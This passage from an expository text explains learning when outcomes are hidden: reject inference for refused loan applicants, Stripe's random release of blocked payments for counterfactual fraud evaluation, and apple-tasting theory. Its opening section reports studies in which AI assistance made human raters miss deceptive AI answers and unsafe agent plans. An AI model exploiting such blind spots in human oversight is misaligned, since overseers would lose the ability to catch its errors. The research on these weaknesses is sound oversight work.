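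With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, which leaves about 167 errors. Based on the study's accuracy figures, the AI was confident in about 125 of these. No person reviewed them, because the system sent people only the cases where the AI was unsure. A developer who relied on such a system would learn only about the mistakes the AI made when it was unsure.

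Search results and quotations also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 82.7 per cent over the full set, up from 75.1 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence to the evidence now made raters worse overall.

Designing help for people is hard when they know that an AI is usually right, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three raters for each item. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order. Others worked through the problem in smaller steps, many of which Gemini had already filled in.

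| | Unassisted | Three answers from Sonnet | Steps from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that would see little reason to worry. But when the models were wrong, assisted raters were wrong too nearly four-fifths of the time. The share of unsafe plans they missed also rose, from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent with Sonnet and 15 per cent with Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the assistance caused the differences, but the pattern matches the DeepMind result for raters who saw the AI's verdicts.

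Specialists also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, into which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They caught 51 per cent of false positives but only 40 per cent of false negatives, where the AI had failed to report something that was there. They also often did not change their own ratings after spotting a problem. They revised 21 per cent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right, so a developer who trained on the final ratings would have missed many of the errors the experts had caught.

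## Loan applicants who were refused: inferring the missing outcomes

The experts who reviewed the teaching videos could look for what the AI had missed. A lender cannot check its refusals this way. It never made those loans, so an applicant it refused who would have repaid never shows up as an error.

This gap affects both the training and the testing of a credit score, a formula that estimates each applicant's risk of default. A lender trains the score on people it accepted in the past and usually tests it on the same kind of people, although it will use the score on everyone who applies. Lenders have tried for decades to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers still disagree about whether it works. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others expect moderate gains.

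### A hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts everyone with a high credit rating and refuses everyone with a low one. A loan officer interviews the people in the middle and accepts half of them, partly on impressions that nobody writes down.

| Credit rating | Applicants | Accepted | Accepted and defaulted | Refused | Refused, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
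| High | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Middle | 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Low | 20 | 0 | – | 20 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 9 | 40 | 22 |

The lender sees every column except the last. It knows that 9 of its 60 borrowers (15 per cent) defaulted. It doesn't know that 31 of the 100 applicants would have defaulted if it had accepted them all, or that 18 of the 40 people it refused would have repaid.

If the lender ignores the refused applicants, it has no examples from the low group. Logistic regression, the standard method, assumes here that the odds of default change by a constant factor from one group to the next. Among accepted applicants, the odds are 1 to 9 in the high group and 1 to 3 in the middle group, so the method estimates odds of 1 to 1 in the low group. That is a default rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate is 70 per cent. The method also estimates a rate of 25 per cent for the middle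 group, while the true rate across all 40 people in that group is 32.5 per cent.

### Labelling the refused applicants

The crudest correction labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. This assumes that the lender has never refused a good applicant, which is the point in question. In the example, it produces 18 false labels. The middle group now appears to have a default rate of 62.5 per cent (25 of 40), so the next score will make the lender even more likely to refuse similar applicants.

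Hard cutoff augmentation uses the existing score to label refused applicants as good borrowers or defaulters. Suppose the lender labels anyone with a predicted risk of 40 per cent or more as a defaulter. The 20 refused applicants in the middle group, with a predicted risk of 25 per cent, all become good borrowers, and the 20 in the low group, at 50 per cent, all become defaulters. This gives 20 defaulters, close to the true 22, but 14 of the 40 labels are wrong. After retraining, the middle group's predicted default rate falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. The method assumes that a score trained on accepted applicants is also accurate for refused ones, and that turning a probability into a certainty does no harm.

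Parceling keeps the predicted probabilities by sorting refused applicants into bands of predicted risk and labeling a share of each band, chosen at random, as defaulters. At the predicted rates, it labels 5 of the 20 in the middle group and 10 of the 20 in the low group. A lender who believes that refused applicants are riskier than their records suggest can raise these rates. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 22 or 23 defaulters, almost exactly the true number, while multiplying them by 2 gives 30. Parceling can therefore handle outcomes that are missing not at random, but only if the lender already knows how much riskier the refused applicants are.

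### Reweighting the accepted ones

Reweighting adds no labels. The lender accepted half of the middle group, so each member's propensity is 0.5 and each accepted person counts twice. This gives an estimate of 10 defaulters among the 40, but the true number is 13. It is too low because the officer also relied on unrecorded impressions, so the outcomes are not missing at random. The low group has no accepted members, so it lacks overlap and gets no weight.

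Overlap can also fail partially. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank that had accepted 63 per cent of existing customers who applied but only 6.5 per cent of new ones. After weighting, one accepted applicant represented 307 people, and the 4,000 accepted applicants together carried only as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

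### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman proposed a model in 1979 for cases where selection depends on something unrecorded. A version for yes-or-no outcomes has one equation for acceptance and one for default:

accept if a(x) + u > 0

default if d(x) + e > 0

Here a(x) and d(x) depend on the recorded features, while u and e stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that u and e are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the officer's impressions don't help predict repayment, and the outcomes are missing at random. If the officer can spot trouble that the records don't show, people with a high e tend to have a low u, and ρ is negative.

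The lender sees outcomes only for people whose u was high enough to get them accepted. If u is scaled to variance 1, its average among these people is φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the height of the normal curve at a(x) and Φ is the probability of acceptance. This ratio, called the inverse Mills ratio, is about 0.8 for someone with an even chance of acceptance. The average of e among the same people is ρ times the ratio. A two-step version of the method first estimates everyone's chance of acceptance, then adds the ratio to the default model as an extra feature, so that its coefficient accounts for the effect of selection.

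The estimated default rate among refused applicants depends on ρ. In the middle group, 5 of the 20 accepted applicants defaulted. If ρ is 0, the model implies that 25 per cent of the refused applicants in that group would also have defaulted. If ρ is −0.26, the figure is 40 per cent, the true rate in the example, and if ρ is −0.5, it is 57 per cent. All three values of ρ fit the data on accepted applicants equally well. To estimate ρ, the lender needs a feature that affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer was on duty. Without one, the estimate depends on the assumption of a normal distribution.

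### Labelling only a few

Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious method called bias-aware self-learning. It works in rounds:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares refused applicants with accepted ones, and the lender sets aside those who are too different. It can also remove those so similar that they would add nothing.
2. A logistic regression trained on the accepted applicants scores a random sample of the rest.
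3. The lender labels only the extremes. In the main test, the first round labelled the safest 1 per cent of the sample as good and the riskiest 2 per cent as bad.
4. A more powerful model, made of many decision trees, trains on the accepted applicants plus the newly labelled ones.
5. The rounds continue until the estimated performance stops improving or a set limit is reached.

In the example, the first step could remove the whole low group, because no accepted applicant resembles anyone in it. The lender might then label three of the refused applicants in the middle group, one as good and two as bad, using other details in their files. The method assumes that the logistic regression's few most confident predictions are correct. It isn't designed to make the training data representative.

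### A lender that approved 1,967 loans at random

Most studies of reject inference test their corrections on accepted applicants, which repeats the original problem of missing outcomes for refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender where three of them worked, which made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had granted 1,967 of these loans without looking at the applicants' scores, so the borrowers included people it would normally have refused.

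Of the randomly approved loans, 66 per cent went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of the loans Monedo had approved by score. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants. If the mix of applicants stayed the same, these figures imply that between 16 and 27 per cent of the people it refused would have repaid.

The researchers trained a score with each correction and tested it on the random sample. They measured ranking accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of accepted loans that would be bad if the lender accepted the applicants the score rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

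| Correction | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label all refusals bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-style model, equations fitted together | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| None (ignore refusals) | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman in two steps, with decision trees for default | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning with filtering | 0.817 | 22.1% |

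Most corrections gained little, and some did serious harm. Even the best would have prevented only about 18 bad loans in every 1,000 granted. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The researchers report standard errors of about 0.001 for the AUC, but those come from averaging 100 runs that all used the same 1,967 loans. With a sample of that size, an AUC near 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.02 either way. Testing every method on the same borrowers removes some of this uncertainty, so the gain from self-learning is probably real, but gaps of 0.005 or less are too small to show that the other corrections helped.

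Monedo's data did not suit Heckman's method, because approvals were fully automated and no loan officer was acting on unrecorded impressions. The method also does badly when the existing score is accurate, because acceptance and default are then so closely related that they are hard to separate. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues let a hidden feature override some of the score's decisions. Heckman's method beat self-learning once the overrides affected more than about 20 per cent of applications. A bank whose staff often overrule the score might therefore find that the methods rank differently from the table.

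In the simulation, the researchers knew every applicant's true outcome, so they could train an ideal score on accepted and refused applicants together. Its AUC was 0.059 higher than that of a score trained on accepted applicants alone, and self-learning recovered 36 per cent of that difference. The best versions of self-learning labelled only about 3 to 9 per cent of the refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the full population, but the harm from wrong labels often outweighed the benefit of better coverage.

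Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) use a similar design in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*. They criticise "blind extrapolation" from accepted to refused applicants, and their method also detects outliers before it assigns labels. A related abstract, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

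### Testing a score without the missing outcomes

The lender also needs to know how well its score works. In the example, the AUC of the three credit ratings is 0.63 among the 60 accepted applicants and 0.77 among all 100, counting ties as half. The ratings look worse among accepted applicants because those applicants resemble one another and are harder to rank. The default rate, however, looks much better among accepted applicants, at 15 per cent instead of the true 31 per cent.

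Kozodoi and colleagues propose Bayesian evaluation, a method that includes refused applicants in the test even though their outcomes are unknown. It assigns each refused applicant a prior probability of default, usually from the score the lender was using at the time. It then draws a random outcome for each of them from that probability and calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats both steps until the average settles.

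With priors of 25 per cent for the middle group and 50 per cent for the low group, the draws average 15 defaulters among the 40 refused applicants. The estimated default rate for all 100 applicants is then 24 per cent, and the estimated AUC is 0.71. Each estimate is a little more than halfway from the value the lender observed to the true value, even though both priors were too low.

The improvement was much larger on the Monedo data. Estimates of the AUC from accepted applicants alone had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.123. With reweighting the error was 0.128, and with Bayesian evaluation it was 0.011. For the share of bad loans, the typical error fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

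Because of these results, the researchers consider better evaluation more promising than better training. The initial error in evaluation was far larger, so there was more to correct. Evaluation can also work with less reliable guesses, because an average over many draws can be accurate even if most individual guesses are unreliable, whereas a wrong label in the training data can introduce a false pattern into the score. Estimating the level of risk correctly also matters when a lender decides how many people to accept, because even with a score that ranks people well, the lender can badly misjudge how many will default.

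Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the value of both improvements using simulated loan amounts and interest rates based on US statistics. Self-learning raised the return per dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and using Bayesian evaluation to choose the acceptance rate raised it by up to 5.67 points. They also quote a gain from evaluation of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, but that would be 7.8 per cent, which is more than their maximum of 5.67 points. Even the lower figure is clearly larger than the gain from self-learning.

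### When the prior has the same blind spot

Bayesian evaluation depends on the prior for the refused applicants, and that prior normally comes from a score trained on accepted ones. In simulations, even badly distorted priors gave better estimates than leaving the refused applicants out. But that was a weak baseline, which predicted about 1 per cent bad loans when the true figure was 21 per cent.

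The problem is more serious when a lender compares an old score with a new one. If the old score supplies the prior, the random outcomes will agree with it on average. If the new score recognises some good applicants whom the old one rated as risky, many of the draws will label them as defaulters, and the new score will be penalised for rating them correctly. The test can therefore correct the estimated level of risk and still hide the good applicants whom the lender has been refusing.

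In *AI-BAAM*, Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a credit score on small businesses in Malaysia whose applications had been approved, then applied it to 264 that had been refused. It rated 256 of them as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low. The researchers conclude that the score captures the real risks behind the refusals, but nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the score agrees with the firm's past decisions, but it would also agree if both underrated the same good businesses.

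### What accepted applicants cannot reveal

Hand and Henley set out the sceptical case in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993). Data on accepted applicants alone cannot show how refused ones would have behaved, so any method of estimating this must add an assumption. In the example, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 40 refused applicants could have been defaulters without changing the lender's records, so the default rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Different methods choose different numbers, and the lender cannot tell from its records which is right.

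Banasik and Crook defined the problem more precisely, using rare data on repayment by people a lender would normally refuse. A suitable logistic regression trained on accepted applicants needs no correction if outcomes are missing at random. If they are missing not at random, it needs one, but the data do not show how large the correction should be. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) concludes that in this second case the correction relies entirely on expert judgement, which nobody can test.

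Monedo's random sample is consistent with this argument. It showed which assumptions had worked for one automated lender, but only because it contained the outcomes that lenders normally lack.

A feature called a shadow variable could in theory replace such a sample. It must help to predict repayment, but must not affect acceptance among people with the same outcome and the same other records. Suppose that in the middle group, 80 per cent of accepted defaulters and 20 per cent of accepted repayers have some such feature. Because it doesn't affect acceptance, the same percentages should hold among refused defaulters and refused repayers. If 9 of the 20 refused applicants have the feature, the share of defaulters among them, p, must satisfy

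0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.45

This gives p = 0.42, or about 8 people, which is correct.

The calculation divides by the difference between the two percentages, here 0.6. If they were 46 and 44 per cent, one more refused applicant with the feature would raise the estimate of p by 2.5, although p can only lie between 0 and 1. Bücker found this weakness in the German bank data, which he and colleagues had first analysed in 2013. That analysis used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because it hardly affected acceptance, but it also hardly predicted repayment. The resulting 95 per cent range for a good applicant's odds of acceptance ran from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of a bad applicant with the same records.

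None of the bank's 13 recorded features would have been suitable. Bücker also checked six features in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender, and found that all six affected acceptance.

He then proves that this is to be expected. Suppose a lender decides using a score that predicts default as well as its type of formula allows. The score uses any feature that improves its predictions, so that feature affects acceptance and cannot be a shadow variable. Any feature the score leaves out adds nothing to the prediction within that type of formula. A better score therefore leaves the lender with less information for checking its refusals.

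The proof has some exceptions. A feature might matter in a way that the formula cannot represent, for example if both very low and very high values are risky and the formula allows only a straight line. A researcher might also be interested in a different outcome or population from the lender's. But recognising a pattern missing from the score requires knowing how repayment works, which is what the lender was trying to learn.

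Lenders can calculate a range instead of a single answer. Bücker considers the assumption that, among people with identical records, a good applicant is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. If the lender in the example also never favours bad applicants, between 5 and 9 of the 20 refused applicants in the middle group would default. The true number is 8. In the German data, nine features were statistically significant predictors among accepted existing customers. When Bücker allowed for this much hidden selection in either direction, only one of them, the lowest class of credit bureau rating, still had an effect whose direction was clear.

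Better results on a standard test are weak evidence that a lender has solved the problem of missing outcomes. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied lenders that repeatedly retrain their scores. According to Bücker's summary, they found that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that the score catches, collapses. They also tested approving a small fraction of the applicants who would otherwise be refused and observing what happened. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but a measure of the quality of refusals improved as the lender approved more. In their experiments, approving 2 to 5 per cent was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

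## Card payments that were blocked: letting a few through at random

Monedo learned about the people it would normally refuse by lending to some of them regardless of score. A payment company can run that kind of test all the time, because it handles a huge number of payments, each worth little. Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and uses a model to give each payment a fraud score. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder may notice the charge and dispute it, which alerts Stripe to the mistake within weeks or months. A blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so Stripe doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent.

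### A fraud model that seemed to get worse

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described how this affected Stripe, where he managed a product group. He said the company trained a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tested it on payments from October. It left out the last two months because disputes take time to arrive. The test went well, so Stripe began blocking every payment that scored above 50. A year later it repeated the procedure with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse, both in the test and in use.

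The drop occurred because the first model had spent the year blocking the fraud it recognised. Those payments had no outcome, so they were missing from the second model's training data, and much of the fraud that remained was fraud the first model had missed. Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but says this was not the reason for such a large drop. In an earlier talk, also called *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat warns that a model trained on the fraud an earlier model missed will be biased towards detecting that kind of fraud. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan says that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier ones had stopped.

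The test data had the same gap. With the easy fraud gone, even an equally good model would have scored lower in October 2014 than in October 2013. Manapat gives no figures that would separate this effect from the real decline.

### A million payments

Stripe's remedy was to let a small share of the blocked payments through at random and see what happened. In Manapat's example, which uses what he calls "fake numbers", Stripe lets through 5 per cent of the payments that score above 50.

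| Score | Payments | Let through | Turned out fraudulent | Turned out legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80 per cent. Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all fraud that scores above the line. Stripe released one blocked payment in 20, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000 among all blocked payments. Adding the 10,000 known frauds below the line gives a total of about 90,000, so recall is about 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89.

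If no blocked payments had been let through, every fraud on record would be one that the model had missed, and measured recall would be zero. By contrast, the symptom assistant's measured sensitivity was too high.

The model's recall is 0.89, but Stripe stopped slightly less fraud, about 76,000 of the 90,000 cases, because it let 4,000 through on purpose. The estimate of 80,000 could be off by about 2,400 in either direction by chance, but recall would still be between 0.886 and 0.892.

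Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* gives a rate of about 1 payment in 1,000. Suppose a million payments include 900 frauds, 800 of them above the line. Releasing 5 per cent of the blocked payments would reveal only about 40 frauds, and the estimate of 800 could be off by 240 in either direction. The method therefore needs a very large number of payments, which Stripe has.

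### Why the weights work

Multiplying by 20 is a simple case of inverse propensity weighting. Let p be the probability that Stripe lets a particular payment through. Let a be 1 if it did so and 0 if it didn't, and let y be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is legitimate. The estimate is

total fraud ≈ sum over all payments of a × y / p

A payment contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is p × y/p = y, its true outcome. Adding up these averages gives the true amount of fraud.

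Reweighting works only if there is overlap and outcomes are missing at random. A lender that reweights its accepted applicants has to assume that both conditions hold. Stripe can guarantee them because it sets the probability of letting each blocked payment through and uses a random number to decide.

Stripe uses the same weights in training. It leaves out the payments it blocked, counts each payment below the line once, and multiplies the penalty for an error on a released payment by 20. In the example, the 905,000 payments with known outcomes include 14,000 frauds, a rate of 1.5 per cent. After weighting, they represent a million payments with 90,000 frauds, or 9 per cent. Stripe has to weight the test data too, or it would again judge the new model mainly on fraud that the old one missed.

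### Spending the budget near the line

Releasing 5 per cent of all blocked payments wastes money. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe learns little by releasing it and somebody probably loses the full amount, whereas one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises. In his examples it is 0.3 at a score of 55, 0.2 at 65, and perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at 100. He imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it knowingly lets through and wants to spend most of it on payments that score near the blocking threshold.

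An invented breakdown of the 100,000 blocked payments shows the difference.

| Score | Blocked | Fraudulent | Released at a flat 5% | Released at a falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 (15%) |
| 60–80 | 30,000 | 22,500 | 1,500 | 900 (3%) |
| 80–100 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 250 (0.5%) |
| All | 100,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 4,150 |

The flat rate lets through 4,000 frauds and the falling rate about 2,400. Yet the falling rate produces three times as much evidence on payments that score between 50 and 60, which Stripe needs to decide whether to raise the blocking threshold to 60.

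For every payment, Stripe logs the score, the release probability, the decision the model would have made and the decision actually taken. Manapat works through a tiny log containing four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraudulent |

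If Stripe blocks every payment that scores above 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 0.56. Fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Stripe can calculate that raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged, without having used that threshold.

This is counterfactual evaluation, which estimates how a decision rule would have performed on cases where a different decision was made. An A/B test compares only the models that are running, but developers can test any number of new models on one old log by rescoring the payments in it. If they try hundreds of models on the same log, they should check the best one on fresh data, because it may have scored best by luck.

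### Large weights and the doubly robust estimator

Small release probabilities make the estimates unstable. Each fraudulent payment adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total, where p is the payment's release probability. That is 19 if p is 5 per cent, 199 if p is 0.5 per cent and 9,999 if p is 1 in 10,000. In the invented breakdown, the estimate of 80,000 frauds is uncertain by about 2,400 at the flat rate and 6,300 at the falling rate. The falling rate saves money and makes estimates near the line more precise, but it makes the estimate of total fraud less precise.

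Stripe ran into this when it tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. The figures jumped because single payments with enormous weights were entering or leaving the window.

Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws payments from the log at random, with repeats, and recalculates the estimate. Doing this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the estimate varies. But the bootstrap can reuse only payments in the log. If 5,000 payments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, there is a 61 per cent chance that Stripe releases none of them. The estimate then includes no fraud from that group, and the error bars don't reflect this omission.

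The doubly robust estimator reduces the problem by combining the weights with a prediction. Let m be a model's predicted probability that a payment is fraudulent. Then

total fraud ≈ sum over all payments of m + sum over payments let through of (y − m) / p

The first sum adds up the model's predictions for all payments, including those Stripe blocked. The second uses the known outcomes to correct those predictions. Suppose m is 0.9 and p is 0.01. With plain weighting, such a payment, if released, adds 100 to the total if it proves fraudulent. Here it adds only 10 to the correction, because the model had already predicted most of that fraud. If it proves legitimate, it subtracts 90 from the correction.

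The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If the propensities are correct, the second sum cancels the model's errors. Wrong propensities don't bias the estimate when the predictions are correct, because y − m then averages zero. A company that sets its own propensities already knows them, so the predictions mainly make its estimate more precise. If the predictions matched the true fraud rate in each of the three score bands, the uncertainty at the falling rate would drop from 6,300 to about 1,600 without letting more fraud through. A lender that has to guess its propensities can still rely on correct predictions, but unrecorded impressions can make both the propensities and the predictions wrong.

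### Repeated attempts and refusals by banks

A fraudster whose payment fails will often try again. If Stripe drew a new random number for each attempt, a fraudster who made ten attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of being allowed, would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The analysis also requires the attempts to be independent, and these would not be. Manapat's solution is to draw one number for the whole checkout session and use it to allow or block every attempt in that session.

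McKenzie explains in the podcast *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* that a card payment goes through only if every party involved agrees, including the bank that issued the card. So the bank may refuse some of the payments that Stripe releases, and those still have no outcome. The bank knows the cardholder's habits, so it probably doesn't refuse payments at random, and Stripe's weights don't correct for that.

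The labels are also imperfect. Stripe's model predicted whether a cardholder would dispute a payment as fraud, and cardholders who never check their statements won't dispute anything. Letting some blocked payments through at random shows whether cardholders dispute them, but it doesn't reveal fraud that cardholders never notice.

### What tasting costs in theory

Letting a payment through corresponds to taking a bite in the apple-tasting problem. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in a 1992 conference paper, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and their 2000 journal version shows how well random tasting works.

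They start with a learner built for full feedback, which hears the truth about every apple. Suppose it would eat at most M₊ bad apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. They then make it taste some of the apples it would have discarded, chosen at random. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result, the new learner's average number of mistakes over T apples is at most

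M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

In the original method the chance of an extra taste declines over time, but a fixed chance p is enough to show where the square root comes from. The extra tastes add at most pT bad apples. When the learner wrongly discards a good kind of apple, it finds out only if that apple is picked for an extra taste, which takes 1/p such mistakes on average. It needs at most M₋ of these corrections, so it wrongly discards at most M₋/p good apples on average. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

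If M₋ is 100 and there are a million apples, the learner should taste 1 per cent of its discards, and the limit is 20,000 mistakes on top of M₊. With 100 million apples, it should taste 0.1 per cent, and the limit is 200,000. The limit rises, but as a share of all apples it falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Helmbold and colleagues also prove that no learner can always avoid these mistakes. If every non-random learner with full feedback can be forced to eat M₊ bad apples or discard M₋ good ones, then every apple taster can be forced to make, on average, at least M₊/2 or √(T × M₋)/4 mistakes, whichever is smaller.

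Raman and colleagues show when the square root applies. If one of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays fixed, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, growth with √T is impossible. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties of apple and only one unknown variety is good. A learner with full feedback can discard every apple until it is told that one was good, so it makes one mistake. An apple taster has to keep tasting apples to find the good variety, and its mistakes grow with √T. If instead only one variety is bad, the taster can eat every apple until it bites into a bad one, so it makes only one mistake.

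Fraud is noisier than this, because two payments with identical records can turn out differently. For such cases, Raman and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule, and find that this excess grows roughly with √T. Full feedback would improve that rate by at most a logarithmic factor. In the long run, then, one-sided feedback need not cause many more mistakes than noise already does.

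Later work has filled in other cases:

- Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that a learner can do without randomness whenever a random one could succeed with an exactly correct rule. Their limit on its mistakes grows with √(T log T).
- *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) finds that the √T rate survives even if the learner also pays each time it switches between tasting and discarding.
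- Devale and colleagues, in November 2026, let the learner choose the order of the apples. For some sets of rules, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples, instead of roughly the square root.

An employer deciding which applicants to interview can choose the order, while a payment company has to take payments as they arrive.

Retraining only on accepted cases avoids the cost of letting some through at random, but it can leave a model permanently wrong, as Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. In their example, one group makes up a tenth of all cases and shares no features with the rest. Its members are only just worth accepting, so an unlucky early sample can put the model's estimate for the group slightly below the acceptance threshold. The model then refuses everyone in the group, gets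 no more data on them and never corrects the estimate.

Their alternative also avoids random selection. It accepts a case if the estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty exceeds the threshold, which makes cases from unfamiliar groups more likely to be accepted. They also cite an earlier study of spam filters by Sculley, in which simple retraining worked better than Helmbold and colleagues' random tasting. Randomness is therefore not always the best way to learn, but it helps with measurement because a fixed rule leaves no overlap between accepted and refused cases.

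### Stripe's practice now

Stripe still experiments on live payments. According to its current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, the company changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure its models and collect data for new ones. The documentation doesn't give the size of the subset or the rule for changing the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the release probability still falls as the score rises. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a summary of what Stripe's engineers have made public, the company's methods for estimating the outcomes of blocked payments are proprietary.

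Stripe also has more options than it did in 2014. Its *Optimizing payments at scale* describes a system that can ask a suspicious customer to solve a puzzle or confirm their identity with their bank, and picks whichever response has the highest expected profit. This leaves fewer payments without an outcome, though a payment still has none if the customer gives up at the identity check.

According to the same guide, Stripe blocks under 0.05 per cent of legitimate payments. Any such figure must be an estimate, because nobody sees how the blocked payments would have turned out. Even at that low rate, a large share of the blocked payments could be legitimate. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds, and Stripe blocks 800 of them along with 500 legitimate payments, or 0.05 per cent of the legitimate ones. Then nearly two in five of the payments it blocks are legitimate.

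Businesses that use Stripe can write their own rules to allow payments that Stripe would otherwise block. Stripe warns them that they have "no way of knowing" which previously blocked payments would have proved fraudulent, and advises them to look through those payments themselves.

### Who pays for the fraud

When a payment in the released sample is fraudulent, the cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it. The business then pays a dispute fee and, if it loses the dispute, the amount of the sale. Too many disputes can also put the business in a card network's monitoring programme, with rising penalties. In its documentation, Stripe holds businesses "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones, and mentions no exception for payments whose scores it has altered.

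Letting a fraudulent payment through costs some businesses more than others. Emily Sands of Stripe points out on McKenzie's podcast that a shop selling physical goods loses the item and the postage, while a software company loses very little. ByteByteGo gives the example of a food delivery company that makes $2 on an order, where one fraudulent order wipes out the profit on nearly 19 good ones. If Stripe let blocked payments through at the same rate for the delivery company and the software company, the delivery company would lose far more money to produce data that improves the model for everyone.

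The businesses also benefit from the released payments. In Manapat's example, 1,000 of the 5,000 were real sales that the model would have blocked, and a better model will block fewer customers in future. McKenzie compares fraud to rent, an expense that a business can choose to bear. This argument works well for a business that sets its own blocking threshold, but less well for random exceptions to the threshold, which the business didn't choose.

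Stripe could meet this objection by paying for the fraud it lets through, asking businesses to opt in, or capping the amount of any payment it releases. These options are possible because the harm is a sum of money, which is limited in advance and can be repaid. A court that released high-risk defendants at random would get data as good as Stripe's, but it could not undo the harm if one of them assaulted someone. Exploration can also run in a safer direction. For example, a symptom assistant could send a few randomly chosen users for a check instead of reassuring them.

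## Defendants who were jailed: using differences between judges

Some judges release many more defendants than others, and researchers can learn from the difference even though no court releases high-risk defendants at random to see what they do.

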